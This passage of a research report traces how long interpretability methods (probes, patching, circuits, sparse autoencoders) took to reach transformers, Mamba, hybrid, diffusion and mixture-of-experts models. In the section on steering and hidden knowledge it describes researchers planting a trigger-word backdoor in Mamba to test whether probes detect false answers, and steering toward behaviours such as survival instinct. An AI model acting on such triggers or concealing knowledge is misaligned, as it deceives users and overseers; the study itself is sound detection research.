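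Nobody has measured how long this delayed interpretability research. Saphra and Wiegreffe write from the older community's side, and Wiegreffe had taken part in the 2019 dispute over attention. Their most suggestive example is sparse coding. Language researchers had worked on sparse encodings since at least 2018, five years before SAEs became popular for transformers. More contact between the two communities might have led someone to try the method on a transformer's neurons sooner. But Saphra and Wiegreffe don't show that anyone in the older community had proposed it as a solution to polysemantic neurons, so the delay could also be close to zero.

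The newer community brought in people and money. The ML Alignment & Theory Scholars programme (MATS) has been an important way into the field since 2021 for people without a background in machine learning. Charities linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, have given millions of dollars in grants for mechanistic interpretability. Saphra and Wiegreffe credit the newer community with much of the field's recent growth.

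Most of this growth came too late to affect the 2021 framework, but it may have sped up what followed. Less than three years after the first circuit was traced in GPT-2, researchers had published automated circuit discovery, SAEs, transcoders and attribution graphs. Newcomers contributed directly to some of this work. Participants in an Anthropic fellowship programme, working with the organisation Decode Research, led the project that publicly released Anthropic's circuit-tracing software in 2025. However, public interest in language models was also growing quickly and would probably have attracted researchers even without the grants.

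In April 2025, Amodei still thought the field was too small. He urged Google DeepMind and OpenAI to put more resources into interpretability and wrote that the field needed many more academics and independent researchers. He was also recruiting for Anthropic, but his competitors would have gained from following his advice.

### When the weights became available

Interpretability researchers need a model's weights, or at least a way to read and change its activations, which a service that only returns text does not provide. The release dates of some widely used models are therefore a good test of whether a lack of access held the field back.

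| Model | Developer | When the weights came out | Who could get them |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Google | Late 2018 | Anyone |
| GPT-2 | OpenAI | February 2019 (smallest version) to November 2019 (largest) | Anyone |
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | Not released | OpenAI staff |
| LLaMA | Meta | February 2023 | Approved researchers, though copies soon leaked |
| Pythia | EleutherAI, a non-profit research group | Early 2023 | Anyone |

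The timing of early papers fits the idea that access to models mattered. Clark and colleagues published their analysis of BERT's attention heads within about eight months of the model's release. Vig and colleagues published their causal tests of GPT-2 fourteen months after the model's smallest version came out.

Limited access to models doesn't explain why no one traced Wang and colleagues' circuit sooner. They found it in the smallest version of GPT-2, which anyone had been able to download for three years and nine months, so a university group could have attempted the same analysis in 2019.

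LLaMA and Pythia were still important because LLaMA gave outsiders a model far more capable than GPT-2, and Pythia let them study how a model's internal structure develops. Pythia came in a range of sizes, each with 154 snapshots saved during training. Anthropic's study of induction heads had relied on about 15 snapshots of each large model, which nobody outside the company could examine. Huben and colleagues used Pythia models for their sparse autoencoders in 2023, only months after the release, though they might have managed with GPT-2, since sparse autoencoders work on that model too.

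The two most recent milestones look more like a result of access to models. Anthropic produced the first feature dictionary for a production model and the first automated traces of how such a model produced individual answers. It used its own closed models, which outsiders could not have examined. The definition of these milestones partly explains this, because requiring a production model favours the companies that own one. But some production models have public weights, so outsiders could have been first.

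Anthropic's researchers had full access to large language models from 2021, yet they had no feature dictionary for one until May 2024. Their breakthrough with sparse autoencoders came on a one-layer transformer that other researchers could have trained themselves. Only people with access to Claude's internals could apply the method to it, but limited access doesn't explain why the method took so long to arrive.

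Olah told 80,000 Hours that safety researchers who depend on models trained by others lag behind, by his rough estimate, six months to a year at a company with large models if they don't work closely with the team that trains them, and perhaps three years in academic labs. Among the reasons were that large models are costly to run and require special software, and that often only the people who trained a model know how to work with it. Olah was explaining why Anthropic should train large models itself, so the estimate supported the company's strategy. The estimate also concerns how old the models available to outsiders are, which is a different matter from how long researchers need to invent a tool, though it is a serious problem for anyone who wants to check the newest systems independently.

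### Software for looking inside a model

Weights are of limited use without software that can interrupt the model partway through its computation. On a small model, activation patching takes only a few lines of code, which create a "hook", a function that runs whenever a chosen layer finishes. A large model is harder because its layers may be spread over several computers, so the program also has to find which machine holds the activation.

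*Garcon* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes Anthropic's solution. Garcon loads a model onto a server and names each point inside it that researchers may want to read or change. A researcher can ask for the activations of the fourth MLP layer, for example, or set one of its neurons to zero, without knowing where that layer is stored.

Garcon can also do calculations on the server. For example, to find which words activate each neuron most, the server can run millions of text examples through the model and keep only the ten highest activations for each neuron. Sending every activation back to the researcher would be orders of magnitude slower. Anthropic came to use Garcon for essentially all of its interpretability research, even on models small enough to run without it.

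Anthropic published a description of Garcon for other labs, but the software depended closely on the company's internal systems. After leaving the company, Neel Nanda became frustrated with the tools available to independent researchers. There was good free software for training and running models, but very little for examining their internals. He therefore wrote TransformerLens, a free library inspired by Garcon. It loads models such as GPT-2 and lets researchers save, edit or replace any internal activation.

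TransformerLens came out in 2022, three years after GPT-2. The lack of such a tool probably slowed people down and discouraged some from starting, but the work was still possible. Vig and colleagues patched GPT-2's neurons and attention heads in 2020. Someone could have built a similar tool for GPT-2 in 2019 if many researchers had wanted one. Anthropic's Garcon took only about 1,000 lines of code, although it relied heavily on software the company had already written.

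### The survey of 184 papers

By 2023 outsiders had better models and software, but many still studied weak models. In *NNsight and NDIF*, Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024) took 184 papers from a recent review of interpretability research and looked up the MMLU score of the largest model with public weights that each paper studied.

MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) is a multiple-choice test with questions from 57 subjects, including law, medicine and mathematics. Each question has four options, so a model that guesses every time scores about 25%. If a model knows a share $k$ of the answers and guesses the rest, its expected score is

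$$k+\frac{1-k}{4}.$$

A score of 40% corresponds to $k=0.2$, or knowing one answer in five. The largest version of GPT-3 scored about 44% in 2020.

Among the papers published since February 2023, 60.6% studied models that score below 40%, even though Meta released LLaMA that month and its largest version scored about 63%. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues conclude that a lack of capable public models can't be the whole explanation and suggest that engineering difficulties may be part of it.

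The memory that large models need supports this. Each weight usually takes two bytes, and a high-end graphics processor (GPU) of the time had 80 gigabytes of memory. The table shows the minimum number of GPUs needed to hold each model's weights alone.

| Number of weights | Example | Memory | 80 GB GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | Smallest GPT-2 | 0.25 GB | 1 |
| 8 billion | Llama 3.1 8B | 16 GB | 1 |
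| 70 billion | Llama 3.1 70B | 140 GB | 2 |
| 405 billion | Llama 3.1 405B | 810 GB | 11 |

According to Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, well-equipped labs can study models with up to about 70 billion weights. Larger models are much harder to study, because researchers have to split them across several machines and adapt their experiments to the split.

But many researchers may have preferred small models. GPT-2 is useful for testing a new method, such as ACDC, because other people have already traced some of its circuits. The survey shows which models researchers used, but not why they chose them. It also estimates missing scores from those of similar models. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues were presenting their own remedy for engineering difficulties, so they had some reason to favor this explanation.

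NNsight is a library that turns an experiment into a file describing which activations to read or change. Researchers can run the file locally or send it to the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a service that keeps large models loaded on its own GPUs. Many researchers share one copy of a model, so they don't each have to load it. In one demonstration, a few lines of code strongly activate three neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, which reverses the meaning of the model's answer. For example, it completes a sentence with "lie" instead of "truth".

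If engineering was the main reason for the 60.6%, the share should fall as such services spread. If it stays high, researchers probably prefer small models for other reasons.

### What the computations cost

"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" (2021) required very little computing power. Most of its example models have two layers or fewer, with 12 heads per layer and 64 dimensions per head. A two-layer model of this size has about 4.7 million attention weights, while GPT-3 has 175 billion weights in total.

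Careful mathematics also reduced the computing power the analysis needed. To test whether a head copies tokens, Elhage and colleagues needed the eigenvalues of a table of about 50,000 rows and 50,000 columns. Because everything a head does passes through its 64 dimensions, this table is the product $AB$ of a tall, narrow matrix $A$ and a short, wide matrix $B$. The product $BA$ has the same non-zero eigenvalues but is only 64 by 64. Shortcuts like this allow calculations that would be very slow on a GPU to run instantly on an ordinary processor.

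Elhage and colleagues write that their example models were small, but that experiments on large models had informed the framework. Those experiments had shown them that large models also contain induction heads, so they had reason to believe a two-layer model was worth studying. Someone without a large model might have given up on such a simple network or studied the wrong parts of it. The claim is plausible but hard to check, since the paper presents results only from the small models. Some of the same evidence was available from GPT-2, which also has induction heads.

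The first SAEs were cheap as well. An SAE with $F$ features on activations of width $d$ has about $2Fd$ weights. Training usually takes around six operations per weight for each example, so the total for $n$ examples is about

$$C\approx 6\times 2Fd\times n.$$

The SAE that Bricken and colleagues mostly studied had 512 inputs and 4,096 features, and was trained on 8 billion examples. Training it would take about $2\times10^{17}$ operations, or a little over half an hour on a GPU doing $10^{14}$ useful operations per second. Running the language model to collect the activations would add to this, but a university lab could still do both.

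Training an SAE for a production model takes far more computing power. The largest one for Claude 3 Sonnet had 33.6 million features. If the model's residual stream has 4,096 dimensions, which is a guess, that SAE would have about 275 billion weights, more than GPT-3, and each billion training examples would take one GPU about 190 days. The SAE covers only one layer, so training one for every layer would multiply the computing power needed by the number of layers.

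Cross-layer transcoders, which Ameisen and colleagues used to trace single answers, cost even more, because each feature needs separate output weights for its own layer and every later one. For a model with $L$ layers and the same number of features in each, this multiplies the number of weights in a set of ordinary transcoders by

$$\frac{L+L(L+1)/2}{2L}=\frac{L+3}{4}.$$

This is about 5 for the 18-layer test model that Ameisen and colleagues used, and it would be almost 25 for a 96-layer model like GPT-3.

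Few universities could pay for this. Olah guessed in 2021 that many academic labs had only a couple of GPUs. Anthropic was spending tens of millions of dollars a year on its computing cluster, though interpretability was only one of its uses. Skilled staff were scarce even there. Researchers maintained the cluster themselves because the company had not yet hired a specialist, and Olah thought a good one could increase the cluster's usable time by more than 10%.

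Computing power explains little of the delay before the first results, since Anthropic took only seven months to go from sparse autoencoders on a one-layer transformer to sparse autoencoders on Claude 3 Sonnet. Much interpretability research doesn't need large computing resources, according to both Amodei and the TransformerLens documentation. For researchers outside the big companies, though, the cost of computing power may delay a result comparable to the one on Claude 3 Sonnet by years.

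### Ranking the causes

The ranking below is inferred from these dates and costs. No study has measured how much each cause contributed. The ranking includes the lack of theory and methods, which earlier evidence showed was important for MLP layers.

| Milestone on language transformers | Most important cause of delay | Less important causes |
|---|---|---|
| Read-outs | No clear shortage after BERT's release | Few suitable public models before BERT |
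| Causal tests | Few people trying | Lack of convenient software |
| Traced circuit | Few people trying | Incomplete theory of how attention heads combine; lack of convenient software |
| Feature dictionary for a production model | No method for separating features in superposition | Computing power and access |
| Automated tracing of single answers | No method for tracing through MLP layers | Computing power and access |

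The low ranking of access and computing power for the traced circuit is fairly secure, because GPT-2 was public and small. The ranking of researchers above theory is less certain. Wang and colleagues published their circuit eleven months after the framework and described it using induction heads and output-value circuits. Without the framework, they might have needed much longer, although a small team had developed it in about a year.

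This conclusion could change if several capable teams tried to trace transformer circuits before 2021 and gave up. The problem would then have been harder than it now seems, and theory would rank first among the explanations for the delay. Researchers rarely publish such failures, so the lack of any known attempt is only moderate evidence that nobody tried.

The causes are also difficult to separate because Anthropic brought together experienced researchers, large models, a computing cluster and specialised software all at once in 2021. The GPT-2 circuit and the first SAEs are more informative because researchers succeeded without a large model. Wang and colleagues found the circuit in a public model, and the work on the first SAEs used a very small network.

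Access and computing power would rank higher if catching up meant that outsiders could check a company's newest model. Anthropic analysed Claude 3 Sonnet within eleven weeks of its release, but researchers elsewhere still can't apply the same method because the model's weights remain private.

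## 2023–2026: how fast the tools reached newer architectures

Since late 2023, developers have released several kinds of language model that depart from the standard transformer. Each release is a smaller version of the 2017 shift to transformers, but this time interpretability researchers already had methods, software and colleagues. If a shortage of people and methods caused most of the earlier delay, researchers should have reached the same milestones much sooner.

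These are easier tests for interpretability than the switch to transformers was. None of the newer architectures has displaced the transformer as fully as the transformer displaced recurrent networks, and most keep large parts of it.

### Mamba's state and its hidden attention

Mamba, which Albert Gu and Tri Dao introduced in December 2023, is a state-space model. A transformer stores keys and values for every earlier token and compares the current token with all of them. Mamba instead carries forward a state of fixed size, so its memory doesn't grow with the length of the text. For each channel of a layer (one number $x_t$ in the vector at position $t$), it updates a short list of numbers $h_t$:

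$$h_t=\bar{A}_t\odot h_{t-1}+\bar{B}_t\,x_t,\qquad y_t=C_t\,h_t$$

The numbers in $\bar{A}_t$ lie between 0 and 1 and set how much of each entry in the old state survives. $\bar{B}_t$ sets how much of the new input enters, and $C_t$ sets what the layer reads out. All three depend on the current input, so the model can keep a name in its state and let a filler word fade. Before this update, a short convolution mixes each position with the few before it. Each layer adds its output to a residual stream, as in a transformer, but there are no separate MLP layers.

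Suppose the state is a single number, half of it carries over at each step, and $\bar{B}$ and $C$ are both 1. The inputs 4, 0 and 2 then produce the states 4, 2 and 3. The final 3 consists of 2 from the latest input and 1 left over from the first.

In March 2024, Ali, Zimerman and Wolf (2024), in *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models*, wrote out this sum for every position. The output at position $i$ is a weighted sum of all the inputs so far, with the weights

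$$\alpha_{ij}=C_i\Big(\prod_{k=j+1}^{i}\bar{A}_k\Big)\bar{B}_j.$$

In the example, the third position gives the three tokens weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1. These weights form a matrix like a transformer's attention map, although they don't have to add up to one and can be negative.

Mamba has far more of these matrices than a transformer. A small Mamba for images has 384 channels per layer, while a comparable vision transformer has three attention heads. Each channel's state usually holds 16 numbers, so the Mamba has 6,144 matrices per layer, compared with the transformer's three. Ali and colleagues averaged them over the channels and adapted two methods that turn attention into heatmaps. On standard tests, the heatmaps did about as well as those for transformers.

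This gave researchers a read-out of Mamba only three months after Mamba was published. But an average over thousands of matrices can hide the few that matter, and the matrices leave out the convolution before the state update and the gate after it. The objection from 2019, that a large weight doesn't prove a token affected the answer, also applies here.

### Steering, lenses and hidden knowledge

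A month later, *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (Paulo, Marshall and Belrose, 2024) tested three transformer interpretability methods on Mamba and on RWKV, another recurrent architecture from 2023. All three methods work on the residual stream, which both architectures have.

The first method was steering, in which researchers average a model's activations over examples of a behaviour, subtract the average over counterexamples, and add a multiple of the difference to its activations while the model runs. Paulo and colleagues measured the effect on two-choice questions about behaviours such as a survival instinct. Steering changed the probability of a behaviour by at most 0.15 in a Mamba with 2.8 billion parameters, and by at most 0.2 in BTLM, a transformer of similar size trained on the same data. For several behaviours, including sycophancy and refusal, steering had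 little or no effect.

The 7-billion-parameter RWKV model also responded less to some kinds of steering than Llama 2 did, though its response was more consistent across layers. The researchers had expected recurrent models to be easier to steer because everything they remember passes through a compressed state. Steering the state worked, but combining it with ordinary steering increased the effect only slightly.

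The second method was the tuned lens, the version of the logit lens that learns a correction for each layer. On Mamba models with 790 million to 2.8 billion parameters and on a 3-billion-parameter RWKV, the provisional predictions improved steadily with depth, as in transformers. In Mamba's earliest layers, however, the lens mostly showed the input tokens, because Mamba uses the same matrix to read tokens in and to produce predictions.

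For the third test, Paulo and colleagues trained the 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba to answer wrongly when the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt and correctly when "Alice" did. They then trained probes on easy questions with "Alice" and tested them on hard questions with "Bob". The probes could still identify the right answer, scoring above 0.7 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Results for the transformer were similar. This is encouraging for probes on recurrent models, but it doesn't show that a probe would detect deception that arose on its own, because the researchers had installed the false answers themselves, with an obvious trigger word.

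Mamba therefore had causal tests about four months after it appeared. RWKV, from May 2023, waited eleven months for the same study.

### Circuits in Mamba

In July 2024, Ensign and Garriga-Alonso published the first attempt to find a circuit in Mamba, *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*. They used a three-name version of the task whose circuit researchers had traced in GPT-2 in 2022. In one example, the first sentence mentions three friends, Isaac, Lucas and Lauren. The second says that Lauren and Isaac gave a necklace to someone and stops before the name, which should be "Lucas". The model was a 48-layer Mamba with 370 million parameters, the smallest that did the task well. Its accuracy was about 96%.

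Several experiments pointed to layer 39:

- **Patching.** Replacing a layer's input with its value from a sentence with a different answer had the largest effect at layers 0 and 39.
- **Removal.** The model also failed when the researchers set the output of either of these layers to zero.
- **Blocking communication.** They stopped every layer from moving information about the names between positions, then restored the layers one at a time, starting with the most useful. Layer 39 always came first. Layer 15 was also in every minimal set, while layer 0 was absent from 82% of them and so probably processes each token where it stands.

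The researchers also found how layer 39 stores a name. Its convolution moves the name one position forward, so the name enters the state at the following token. For each name, they averaged the input to the state at that position over many sentences. Subtracting one name's average and adding another's changed the answer to the intended name more than 95% of the time, which is strong evidence that the layer represents names as directions. The averages were interchangeable among the first three names in the prompt, but much less so with the repeated names in the second sentence, so some earlier layer must mark a name as a repetition.

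Ensign and Garriga-Alonso looked for the rest of the circuit by estimating the importance of each connection from gradients and then pruning the result with ACDC. The remaining graph was 88% accurate on new sentences. It shows which layers communicate, but the researchers could not explain what happens before layer 39, how later layers turn its output into a name, or why the names move one position. This is only a partial equivalent of the GPT-2 circuit, in which each of 26 heads has an identified role. Still, it came seven months after the architecture, and all the experiments ran on one type of workstation graphics card.

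In October 2024, *Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues) traced a simpler circuit in a Mamba model with 130 million parameters. The circuit performs induction, as in the earlier example where "lamp" should follow "blue lamp and blue". Mamba has to do this without attention heads.

The researchers used path patching and found that the state of layer 17 matters most. At the word "and", that layer's convolution combines "blue" and "lamp" from the two preceding positions and writes both into the state. When the second "blue" arrives, the layer can read out "lamp". The convolution therefore plays the same role as the transformer's previous-token head. The information enters the state one position late, as in Ensign and Garriga-Alonso's experiments. The layer could in principle write it at "lamp", and nobody knew why it didn't.

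The explanation of the induction circuit covers the main steps of the task, so this circuit is the better candidate for the first one traced in Mamba, ten months after the architecture's release. Wang and colleagues compared it with the transformer's circuit by inspection and did not measure the similarity numerically.

### Whether Mamba learns the same features

The same study trained the first SAEs on Mamba. It compared the 130-million-parameter Mamba with Pythia-160M, a transformer trained on the same text, using an SAE with 24,576 features for every layer of both models. For each Pythia feature, the researchers looked for the Mamba feature whose activity correlated most closely with its own over a million tokens.

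| Comparison with Pythia's features | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| Mamba | 0.74 |
| Pythia trained again from a different random start | 0.76 |
| A second set of SAEs on the same Pythia | 0.81 |

Changing the architecture therefore reduced the match only slightly more than retraining the same architecture did. Individual neurons showed almost no similarity between the two models, so a comparison without SAEs would have suggested the opposite. Matching features also appeared at similar relative depths, with layer 6 of Pythia's 12 corresponding to about layer 12 of Mamba's 24. Repeating the comparison with RWKV supported the same conclusion.

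The averages probably overstate Mamba's similarity to Pythia slightly. Mamba has twice as many layers, so each Pythia feature had about 590,000 candidates to match instead of 295,000, which makes a high best score more likely. The closest matches were mostly simple features that respond to a single token. Features for broader themes usually correlated less, even when they seemed to have the same meaning.

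In September 2026, *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (Nagaraj, Joshi and Kunder, 2026) reported that 99.98% of Mamba's features align with a transformer's. This is much weaker evidence than it appears, because the highest overlap for any pair of features was 0.41. Overlap here is the number of tokens on which both features are active, divided by the number on which at least one is. At 0.41, two features that are each active on 100 tokens share about 58 of them.

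Nagaraj and colleagues counted anything above 0.35 as aligned, a threshold they took from the results. They acknowledged that they had no baseline for chance. Chance overlap can be high when features are active often. For example, two unrelated features that are each active on half of all tokens overlap by 0.33. Without a baseline, we can't tell from the 99.98% figure whether the features match in meaning.

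The dictionaries also differed in size, with 12,288 features for a 130-million-parameter Mamba and 32,768 for a 70-million-parameter Pythia. In one of the few poorly matched pairs, the Pythia feature responded only to line breaks after times in tables, while the Mamba feature also responded to slashes in web addresses, hyphens and capital letters in foreign words. Nagaraj and colleagues suggested that Mamba's limited state forces it to combine unrelated things. But a smaller dictionary also tends to combine features, as Bricken and colleagues' base64 features had shown. The 2024 comparison is better evidence because its dictionaries were the same size.

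### Hybrid models in public use

By 2026, developers mostly used recurrent layers in combination with attention. These hybrid models have several recurrent layers, each with a fixed-size state, for every layer of ordinary softmax attention. The recurrent layers may be Mamba-2 (a successor to Mamba) or a form of linear attention such as Gated DeltaNet. In the usual explanation, attention looks up exact information while the recurrent layers track a changing situation. *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (2026) develops this explanation mathematically.

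Several hybrids have public weights:

| Model | Layers combined with attention | Published interpretability results |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 (Alibaba, February 2026) | Gated DeltaNet | SAEs from the developer; a retrieval circuit |
| Granite 4.0-H (IBM, October 2025) | Mamba-2 | A retrieval circuit |
| Olmo Hybrid 7B (2026) | Gated DeltaNet | No dictionary or circuit known |
| Nemotron-H (Nvidia, 2025) | Mamba-2 | No dictionary or circuit known |
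| Kimi Linear (Moonshot, 2025) | A variant of Gated DeltaNet | No dictionary or circuit known |

Qwen3.5, a production model in which most layers don't use softmax attention, has the best tools because its developer made them. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a free set of SAEs for several Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, came out in May, three months after Qwen3.5's release. Alibaba Cloud presents it as useful for classifying data and improving training as well as for studying the models. Neuronpedia lets anyone browse the features of the 2-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model, though visitors can't yet run their own text through it.

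Circuit analysis followed in November 2026. Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026), in *Who Asks, Who Answers*, gave models a list of eight pairs, such as "cherry=steel" and "mango=wood", and asked for the value of one key. They first cut off the 32-layer Qwen3.5-9B after each layer in turn and checked which of the eight values scored highest. Results stayed at chance until they kept layer 19 (counting from zero), a softmax layer. Keeping it raised the score to 0.67, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is the full model. They called this layer the reader.

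Removing the block of three recurrent layers just before the reader cut the reader's attention to the right entry from 0.83 to 0.06. The model still answered every question correctly because later softmax layers recovered the answer, which made the block seem unimportant. GPT-2's backup heads had made removal experiments misleading in a similar way.

Zeng and colleagues got a clearer result by transplanting the block's output. They took the output at the last position of a prompt that asked about "banana" and inserted it into a prompt with the same list that asked about "ginger". The model then gave the value for "banana" in 99% of cases, while transplanting any other block's output had no effect. Copying only the block's recurrent state worked equally often. Further tests showed that the block mainly changes the reader's query and has little effect on the keys. The recurrent layers therefore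 help determine what the attention layer looks for, a role that the usual division of labour leaves out.

The researchers also moved the block between models. They fitted linear maps between the activations of Qwen3.5-9B and a 7-billion-parameter Granite, then replaced two of Granite's blocks with the one from Qwen. Granite's accuracy was then 94%, compared with zero when they removed the blocks without replacing them. Moving Granite's blocks into Qwen worked much less well, giving 46% accuracy compared with 75% for the intact model. This may be partly because Granite spreads the computation over two blocks with an attention layer between them, and the researchers did not transplant that layer.

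The results are less simple in larger models. The researchers had to transplant five blocks together to redirect Qwen3.5-27B, yet removing all five left its accuracy at 100%. In the 35-billion-parameter version, transplanting three blocks together redirected only 75% of answers. The circuit explains one artificial task, and the researchers left the MLP layers in place during the main experiments. Even so, it meets this report's definition of a traced circuit, and they tested it on models over 200 times as large as the smallest GPT-2.

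Interpretability researchers can also now compare architectures under controlled conditions. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) studies massive activations, a few numbers inside a model that become far larger than the rest. It covers five kinds of recurrent layer at two model sizes, 340 million and 1.3 billion parameters, and varies the number of full-attention layers from zero upwards for each kind. In the hybrids, which combine recurrent and full-attention layers, massive activations form spikes just before the attention layers. These measurements are read-outs, but they isolate the effect of one architectural choice much better than comparisons between unrelated models do.

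### Text that doesn't appear in order

A diffusion language model usually still uses a transformer, but it generates text by gradually filling in an answer that starts out entirely blank. At each step it predicts all the missing tokens, keeps some of the predictions and blanks out the rest. It might settle the last word of a sentence before the first, and each prediction can use the text on both sides. LLaDA, an 8-billion-parameter model from February 2025, showed that this method could work at the scale of ordinary language models.

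Diffusion language models cause problems for methods that assume a single next token. A researcher who patches an ordinary model can measure the score of the next word, but a diffusion model predicts many positions at once. The activations at each position also change from step to step, as the position starts as a blank and later becomes a word. Researchers have to decide whether to train an SAE on activations from one of these states or both, and at which steps and positions to steer the model.

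*DLM-Scope* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, February 2026) introduced the first sparse autoencoders (SAEs) for diffusion language models, a year after LLaDA. The team trained separate SAEs on blank and filled positions in LLaDA and Dream-7B, with about 16,000 features at each of six layers. Replacing a language model's activations with an SAE's imperfect reconstruction normally makes the model's predictions worse. In the early layers of the diffusion models, the replacement sometimes improved predictions slightly, an effect that was much weaker or absent in ordinary language models.

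They steered the text by adding a feature's direction at each of 30 steps, then scored how strongly the intended concept appeared, adjusted for fluency. In the deepest layer they tested, Dream's best score was 0.38, compared with −0.02 for Qwen2.5-7B, the ordinary model that Dream's developers started from. In one of the middle layers, however, Qwen scored 0.14 and Dream at most 0.11. The diffusion model also allows repeated corrections at the same positions, so its higher scores don't show that its features are better.

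The SAEs also made it possible to compare the orders in which the model can fill in positions. The active features changed relatively little from step to step when the order was random, but when the model filled in the most confident positions first, they changed more at the start and then stabilized. This comparison doesn't arise for ordinary language models, which always write from left to right.

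A month earlier, Kong, Lee and Jo had compared the circuits of two diffusion models, Dream and DiffuLLaMA, with those of the autoregressive models that developers had retrained to make them (*Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models*, 2026). For each task, they selected the 1,000 connections with the highest estimated importance in each model.

Qwen2.5 and Dream shared about 320 of these connections on the indirect-object task, but only about 16 on a puzzle that requires combining numbers to reach a target. On the puzzle, the average depth of the important components also moved from around layer 16 to layer 5. The other pair of models showed the same shift towards early layers. A likely reason is that the indirect-object task depends only on earlier text, while the puzzle benefits from considering the whole answer at once.

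Kong and colleagues stressed that these are not complete circuits. They chose 1,000 connections to make the models comparable and used only questions that both models answered correctly, which included about 20% of the number puzzles. Both diffusion models began as ordinary transformers, which may explain some of the overlap. In November 2026, Barez and colleagues still described mechanistic understanding of diffusion models as lacking.

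### Why patching is harder with experts

A mixture-of-experts model replaces each MLP layer with many smaller ones, called experts, and a router that selects a few of them for each token. If $g_i(x)$ is the weight the router gives to expert $E_i$ and $S(x)$ is the set it selects, the output is

$$y=\sum_{i\in S(x)} g_i(x)\,E_i(x).$$

The idea is slightly older than the transformer, so there is no obvious date from which to measure a lag. The idea matters because many leading models now use it.

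Activation patching gives ambiguous results in these models. Suppose a later router gives expert A a score of 2.0 and expert B 1.9, and selects only the higher-scoring one. If patching an earlier layer lowers A's score by 0.2, B runs instead, and the output may change a lot even though the patched information was barely relevant. Barez and colleagues point out that this makes it hard to separate the direct effect of a patch from the effect of rerouting. Researchers could hold the later selections fixed, much as Ameisen and colleagues fixed the attention weights, but the explanation would then leave out why the model chose those experts.

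Gradient-based estimates also miss changes in which experts the router selects. A gradient describes the effect of a very small change, which usually leaves the selection as it was, even when a slightly larger change would bring in a different expert. The number of possible routes is also very large. A router that picks two of eight experts has 28 possible selections per layer, and one that picks eight of 256 has about 410 trillion.

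Early studies mostly described which experts were active on which text. *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) notes that DeepSeek's work on expert specialisation had no causal validation, and that evidence for a "standing committee" of experts active in every subject was also only observational. It changes the architecture so that each expert can write only one direction to the residual stream. Researchers can then translate that direction into words and edit it. This makes explanations easier to test but, like SoLU in 2022, doesn't help with models that are already trained.

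*RouterInterp* (October 2026) interprets experts without changing them. It finds the SAE features that best predict when the router selects an expert, collects text on which both the features and the expert are active, and has a language model summarise the pattern. No single concept explained when an expert was active, but combinations of features did. Experts therefore pose the same problem as polysemantic neurons, and researchers again used SAEs to address it.

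SAEs on the residual stream avoid the routing problem because they use only the activations after a layer has combined its experts' outputs. This is why Qwen-Scope could cover dense and mixture-of-experts models with one training procedure. These SAEs show what information is present, but not which experts added it.

### Reasoning without words

Some models carry out intermediate reasoning in their activations instead of writing it as text. In December 2024, *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, by Hao and colleagues at Meta, introduced Coconut, which feeds a model's last hidden vector back in as its next input without converting it into a token. The same paper included a way to interpret the hidden steps, so by this measure there was no initial lag. Hao and colleagues made the model switch back to text after different numbers of hidden steps and examined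 the probabilities of its next words. On a logic task, they found that a single hidden step could represent several possible lines of reasoning at once.

A second kind of model repeats the same layers several times before producing each token. One example, Huginn, has 3.5 billion parameters and appeared in February 2025. Five months later, Lu and colleagues' *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* used the logit lens and a related method to look for intermediate results of arithmetic problems in Huginn's repeated layers. It found only limited evidence of step-by-step reasoning, and the two methods gave inconsistent results depending on the layer.

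### Easy and hard transfers

| Architecture | Read-outs | Causal tests | Traced circuit | Feature dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba (December 2023) | 3 months | 4 months | 7 months (partial) to 10 months (induction) | 10 months, on a small research model |
| Hybrids (since Jamba, March 2024) | By mid-2025 | By mid-2025 | 2 years 8 months | 2 years 2 months, on a production model |
| Diffusion language models (since LLaDA, February 2025) | At most 11 months | At most 11 months | Only partial, 11 months | 1 year, on research models |
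| Transformer in language (June 2017) | At most 2 years | 1 year 11 months to 2 years 10 months | 5 years 5 months | 6 years 11 months |

Read-outs and steering transferred easily because they need little more than a vector at each position. Mamba, RWKV, the hybrids and most diffusion models have a residual stream, so researchers could apply lenses, probes and SAEs to them with few changes. For methods that depended on attention, such as the heatmaps, researchers found an equivalent with a short derivation.

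Finding circuits took more work because researchers had to work out what the new components do. Tracing the partial name circuit in Mamba required experiments on its convolution and state, which have no counterpart in GPT-2. Researchers still succeeded within a year on small models and simple tasks, but they chose tasks that others had already traced in transformers, so they knew what a solution might look like. None of these studies produced an automated trace of a single answer like those for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

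Extending the tools to production models also depended on the developers. Alibaba provided SAEs for Qwen3.5 within three months, while several other hybrids had none. The method had already worked on Mamba in 2024, so for a hybrid, the two-year interval since Jamba mostly reflects how long it took a developer to decide that SAEs were worth making.

These trials are mild, which could bias the lags in either direction. The newer models resemble transformers, so the tools are easier to transfer, but fewer people use these models, so researchers have less reason to try. Mamba is the clearest example of the second effect. Its first SAEs came after ten months, yet almost two years later Nagaraj and colleagues had to train their own because they found no robust public ones for its middle layers.

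## What the lag suggests about the next change of architecture

Researchers took more than seven years to trace a circuit in a CNN, but only ten months to trace one in Mamba. How long the next architecture stays poorly understood depends on which of these cases it resembles.

| Architecture and starting date | Read-outs | Causal tests | Traced circuit | Feature dictionary | Automated tracing of single answers |
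|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNNs (December 2012) | 11 months | Unclear | 7 years 3 months | More than 11 years | Not reached |
| Language transformers (June 2017) | At most 2 years | 1 year 11 months to 2 years 10 months | 5 years 5 months | 6 years 11 months | 7 years 9 months |
| Vision transformers (October 2020) | About 1 year or less | 2 years 2 months | 4 years 11 months | 3 to 4 years | 4 years 11 months |
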